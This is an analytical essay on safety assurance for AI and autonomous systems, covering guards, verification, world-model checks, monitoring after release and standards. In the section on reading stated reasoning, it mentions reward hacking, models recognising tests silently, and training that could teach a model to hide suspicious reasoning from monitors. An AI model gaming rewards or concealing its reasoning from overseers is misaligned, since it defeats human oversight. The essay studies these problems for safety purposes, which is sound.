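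Developers could easily miss the problem, because there is a 74% chance that 30,000 tests of the pair produce no shared failure. Ruling out a shared failure rate of one in 100,000 takes 300,000 tests without a shared failure, and supporting the figure of one in 100 million takes 300 million. Adding a second system doesn't reduce the number of tests needed unless there is another reason to believe that the failures are independent.

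Safety engineers examine a design for reasons its systems might fail together. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes common-mode failures from common-cause failures. In a common-mode failure, systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a software design. In a common-cause failure, one event, such as a flood, disables them all. A guard that runs on the same language model as the agent is exposed to common-mode failures, although Tang and colleagues found that such a guard still caught many risks that the agent ignored.

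*Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) raises a puzzle about any component that supervises and adjusts another. If engineers could list the conditions in which the supervisor should intervene, they could have built the ordinary controller to handle them. The supervisor is useful only if it can detect conditions that the controller can't, so it needs a fundamentally different model of the world. Burton and McDermid think machine learning might provide one. That would make the supervisor more independent, but also harder to verify.

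### The case for trusting learned parts

Other researchers think learned components can themselves be shown to be trustworthy. They write requirements for a network, identify its hazards, collect training data that cover both, and analyse and test the trained network. The best evidence for this approach comes from small networks with precisely defined tasks, such as the ACAS Xu prototype. Researchers proved safety properties of this prototype for whole ranges of inputs. Researchers have also verified some properties of systems that detect traffic lanes.

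Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these methods don't yet scale to a self-driving car's object detector. Many of the proofs also concern robustness, meaning that a small change to an image doesn't change the network's answer. A robust network can still be wrong, for example by always classifying a pedestrian as a shadow.

The case for learned parts is stronger where failures do less harm. If the worst thing an AI office assistant can do is waste an hour of somebody's time, a failure rate of one in 1,000 might be acceptable, and 3,000 trials without a failure would support it. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistical testing may be enough for applications like this, but they add that ordinary AI benchmarks don't qualify. Testers would have to draw the tasks at random from the work the assistant will really do.

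Refusing to trust any learned part also limits what a guard can do. Without learned perception, it probably can't tell a child from a bollard, so it can't slow down only for the child. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both approaches and describe a spectrum between them. They seem to be right about failure rates near one in a billion, which nobody has shown a learned perception system to achieve. At one in 1,000, the better choice depends on how well the tests represent real use.

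### Checking the rules for conflicts and gaps

Engineers can check precisely written rules more completely than any other part of the system. The need for such checks became clear with the expert systems of the 1980s, which drew conclusions from large collections of rules. Each rule might be reasonable, but together the rules could contradict one another or leave cases uncovered.

Suppose a driverless car has two rules. After hitting something that might be a person, it must stay still. If an emergency vehicle needs the lane, it must move out of the way.

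| Might have hit a person | Emergency vehicle needs the lane | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nothing |
| Yes | No | Stay still |
| No | Yes | Move |
| Yes | Yes | Stay still and move |

A program can find the conflict in the last row by checking every combination of conditions. Twenty yes-or-no conditions give about a million combinations, which are easy to check, and modern solvers can handle many more without listing them all. The program can also report combinations that no rule covers. Where rules conflict, people then have to decide which takes priority.

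The check can't reveal that the table needs another condition, such as whether somebody is underneath the car. It is also of little use for plain-English rules that a language model interprets, as in SafePred. Whether two such rules conflict may depend on how the model interprets a word like "necessary" in a particular case.

### Comparing the world model with what happened

Developers can check some of a system's estimates after the event. The car in the parked-van example estimated the probability of a hidden child at 0.001, and its decision to drive on was right as long as the true probability was below 0.005. After the car passes a van, its rear camera can record whether a child was behind the van.

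If developers collect 600 scenes of one kind and find no child in any of them, the upper limit on the probability of a child being present is 3/600, or 0.005, which is just low enough to support driving on. Outside the school, where the true probability was 0.02, they would expect to find a child in about 12 of the 600 scenes, so they would discover the error quickly and without anyone being hurt.

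However, they have to look at school scenes separately. If these make up 1% of the vans that the car passes, and 0.001 is correct everywhere else, the average probability is

$$0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.02 \approx 0.0012$$

The model's figure then looks almost right. Four yes-or-no features, such as whether a school is nearby and whether it is raining, divide the scenes into 16 kinds. Checking every kind would take 9,600 scenes, 600 for each. With a more realistic risk limit, a thousand times stricter, developers would need 600,000 scenes of each kind. The check also covers only features that someone thought to record, such as a nearby school.

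Burton and McDermid add that past data are an unreliable guide to future risk because the surroundings keep changing. A street that is quiet when developers collect their data may have a new school on it a year later.

### Restricting where the system works

A narrower operational design domain can remove a problem engineers don't know how to solve. A driverless shuttle on its own fenced track, for instance, doesn't need sophisticated perception. Some tasks are also easier to assure than others. Burton and McDermid contrast a system that reads speed-limit signs and warns the driver with one that recognises pedestrians in a city.

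Knowing where a machine will work also tells engineers which safeguards it needs. McDermid and colleagues use the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach. A safety case that didn't specify where the robot would work would have to cover both places and every other use.

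Bloomfield and Rushby suggest making guards simpler by dividing a car's domain into smaller ones, each with its own backup guard. In slow traffic, a forward radar with emergency braking may be enough. On a motorway, a guard could use cameras to look further ahead and adjust the speed more gently. Each guard has to work only in its own conditions, but the car also needs a reliable detector to choose between them, which Bloomfield and Rushby think might be simple enough to build without AI.

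Leahy and colleagues distinguish a car leaving its domain from a car whose model misrepresents the domain it is in. If the car's domain was city streets in dry weather, detecting departures from that domain would not have helped with the parked van, because the car never left it.

### Reading the system's stated reasoning

A language model's written reasoning seems to offer a direct view of its world model and how it applies the rules. By reading the reasoning of OpenAI's o1, testers found cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as its designers intended. McDermid and colleagues regard this as early evidence that such reasoning is useful in evaluating safety.

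Reasoning that looks harmless is much weaker evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of an agent's plans are dangerous, that its reasoning reveals the danger in 60% of those cases, and that reviewers never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing wrong, the probability that the plan is dangerous is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.4}{0.01 \times 0.4 + 0.99} \approx 0.4\%$$

Reading the reasoning has cut the estimated risk by a little more than half. If the reasoning reveals only 10% of dangerous plans, the same result leaves an estimated risk of 0.9%, hardly less than before. Reviewers can't tell which estimate applies unless they have another way to identify dangerous plans.

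There are reasons to expect a low figure. In the AURA-Eval tests, the reasoning in the most common kind of unsafe case never mentioned the risk. Models can also recognise a test without saying so, and training that penalises suspicious reasoning could teach a model to leave that reasoning out.

Stated reasons are more useful when something else can check them. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a lending system that rejects an application with the explanation that it would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. A separate program can compare this explanation with the lender's policy and reject the decision if the two don't match. This check works whether or not the explanation describes how the system reached its decision. Similarly, if an agent's stated reason for deleting a folder is that last night's backup contains a copy, a guard can look in the backup.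 A claim that nobody needs the files would be much harder to check.

### Assurance after release

Because tests before release can't cover everything, developers need to keep checking the assumptions in the assurance case while the system is in use. A *safety performance indicator* is a measurement with a threshold that shows whether a claim in the case still holds. If the claim is that a car stays at least a metre from pedestrians, developers can count how often it comes closer. Frequent breaches may mean that a car's sensors are dirty if only that car is affected, but suggest a fault in the design or the assurance case if they occur across the fleet.

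Such breaches should be much more common than collisions, so they can give an early warning. Developers could also use an indicator to test the risk estimates. If a fleet's estimates for a week add up to ten expected cases of emergency braking and there are 25, the estimates are almost certainly too low somewhere. This test wouldn't show whether the estimates are right for accidents that are too rare to count.

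Aviation has long worked similarly. Airlines report incidents, investigators look for the cause, and the FAA can order repairs or ground a fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-term safety, even if some repairs are imperfect. But repairs would help much less in a system like the one with 100,000 rare faults, where each repair removes only a hundred-thousandth of the risk.

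Updating an assurance case by hand is slow and expensive. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes automating part of the work. Its example is a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. The robot slows down if the radiation passes one limit, and stops and waits for retrieval if the radiation passes a higher one. Model checkers verify the controller and calculate the probabilities of different mission outcomes. When a property or a probabilistic result changes, a software tool rebuilds the corresponding part of the assurance case.

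Abeywickrama and colleagues have worked out only this design stage in detail. They also propose monitors that would reopen a claim if confidence in it fell below a threshold, such as 95%, while the robot was running. The tool can keep the assurance case consistent with the model, but people still have to judge whether the model requires the right behaviour, including whether the robot should stop and wait where it has just measured the most radiation.

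Leahy and colleagues would like a system to assess how far a change has weakened its original verification. It could then warn its users or run new tests. Somebody would also have to verify the component that makes this assessment.

### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example because a sensor has limited range. It requires developers to search repeatedly for *triggering conditions*, situations that expose such a weakness. They must then change the design or restrict where the vehicle operates, and argue that the conditions they haven't found are sufficiently unlikely. In the parked-van example, the school is a triggering condition. Developers who found it could correct the estimated probability of a hidden child or keep the car away from schools.

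Burton and McDermid identify two gaps in this standard. It doesn't explain how to set a numerical limit for the conditions that remain unknown, and it doesn't address how a vehicle should respond when it encounters one. The second gap matters most for on-board risk reasoning, which is meant for such conditions.

UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators. A developer could choose indicators that compare risk estimates with outcomes, as in the fleet example. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. McDermid and colleagues describe work of this kind as an extension of established safety engineering that treats AI as one part of a larger system. While ISO was still drafting ISO/PAS 8800, Burton and McDermid expected developers to need further guidance for particular uses and types of AI, and they weren't sure the document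 would deal adequately with monitoring after release.

None of the three standards appears to have requirements specifically for a system that estimates the risk of its own actions, but they can still apply to one indirectly, since a wrong risk estimate is a weakness like any other. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles are also general. They require tests in a fixed set of scenarios, an assessment of the safety concept and of the simulation tools, and reports from vehicles in service. One target under discussion in Europe is at most one hazardous event per ten million hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 30 million hours without a hazardous event.

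Where the standards don't fit, Burton and McDermid give regulators three options. They can restrict the system until existing standards cover it, accept a safety argument that other measures are equally effective, or prohibit the system, which Burton and McDermid concede may seem draconian. The first option suits the Fraunhofer design because engineers can certify its last layer separately. Burton and McDermid think systems that can change their own goals should not perform safety-related tasks in open surroundings at all.
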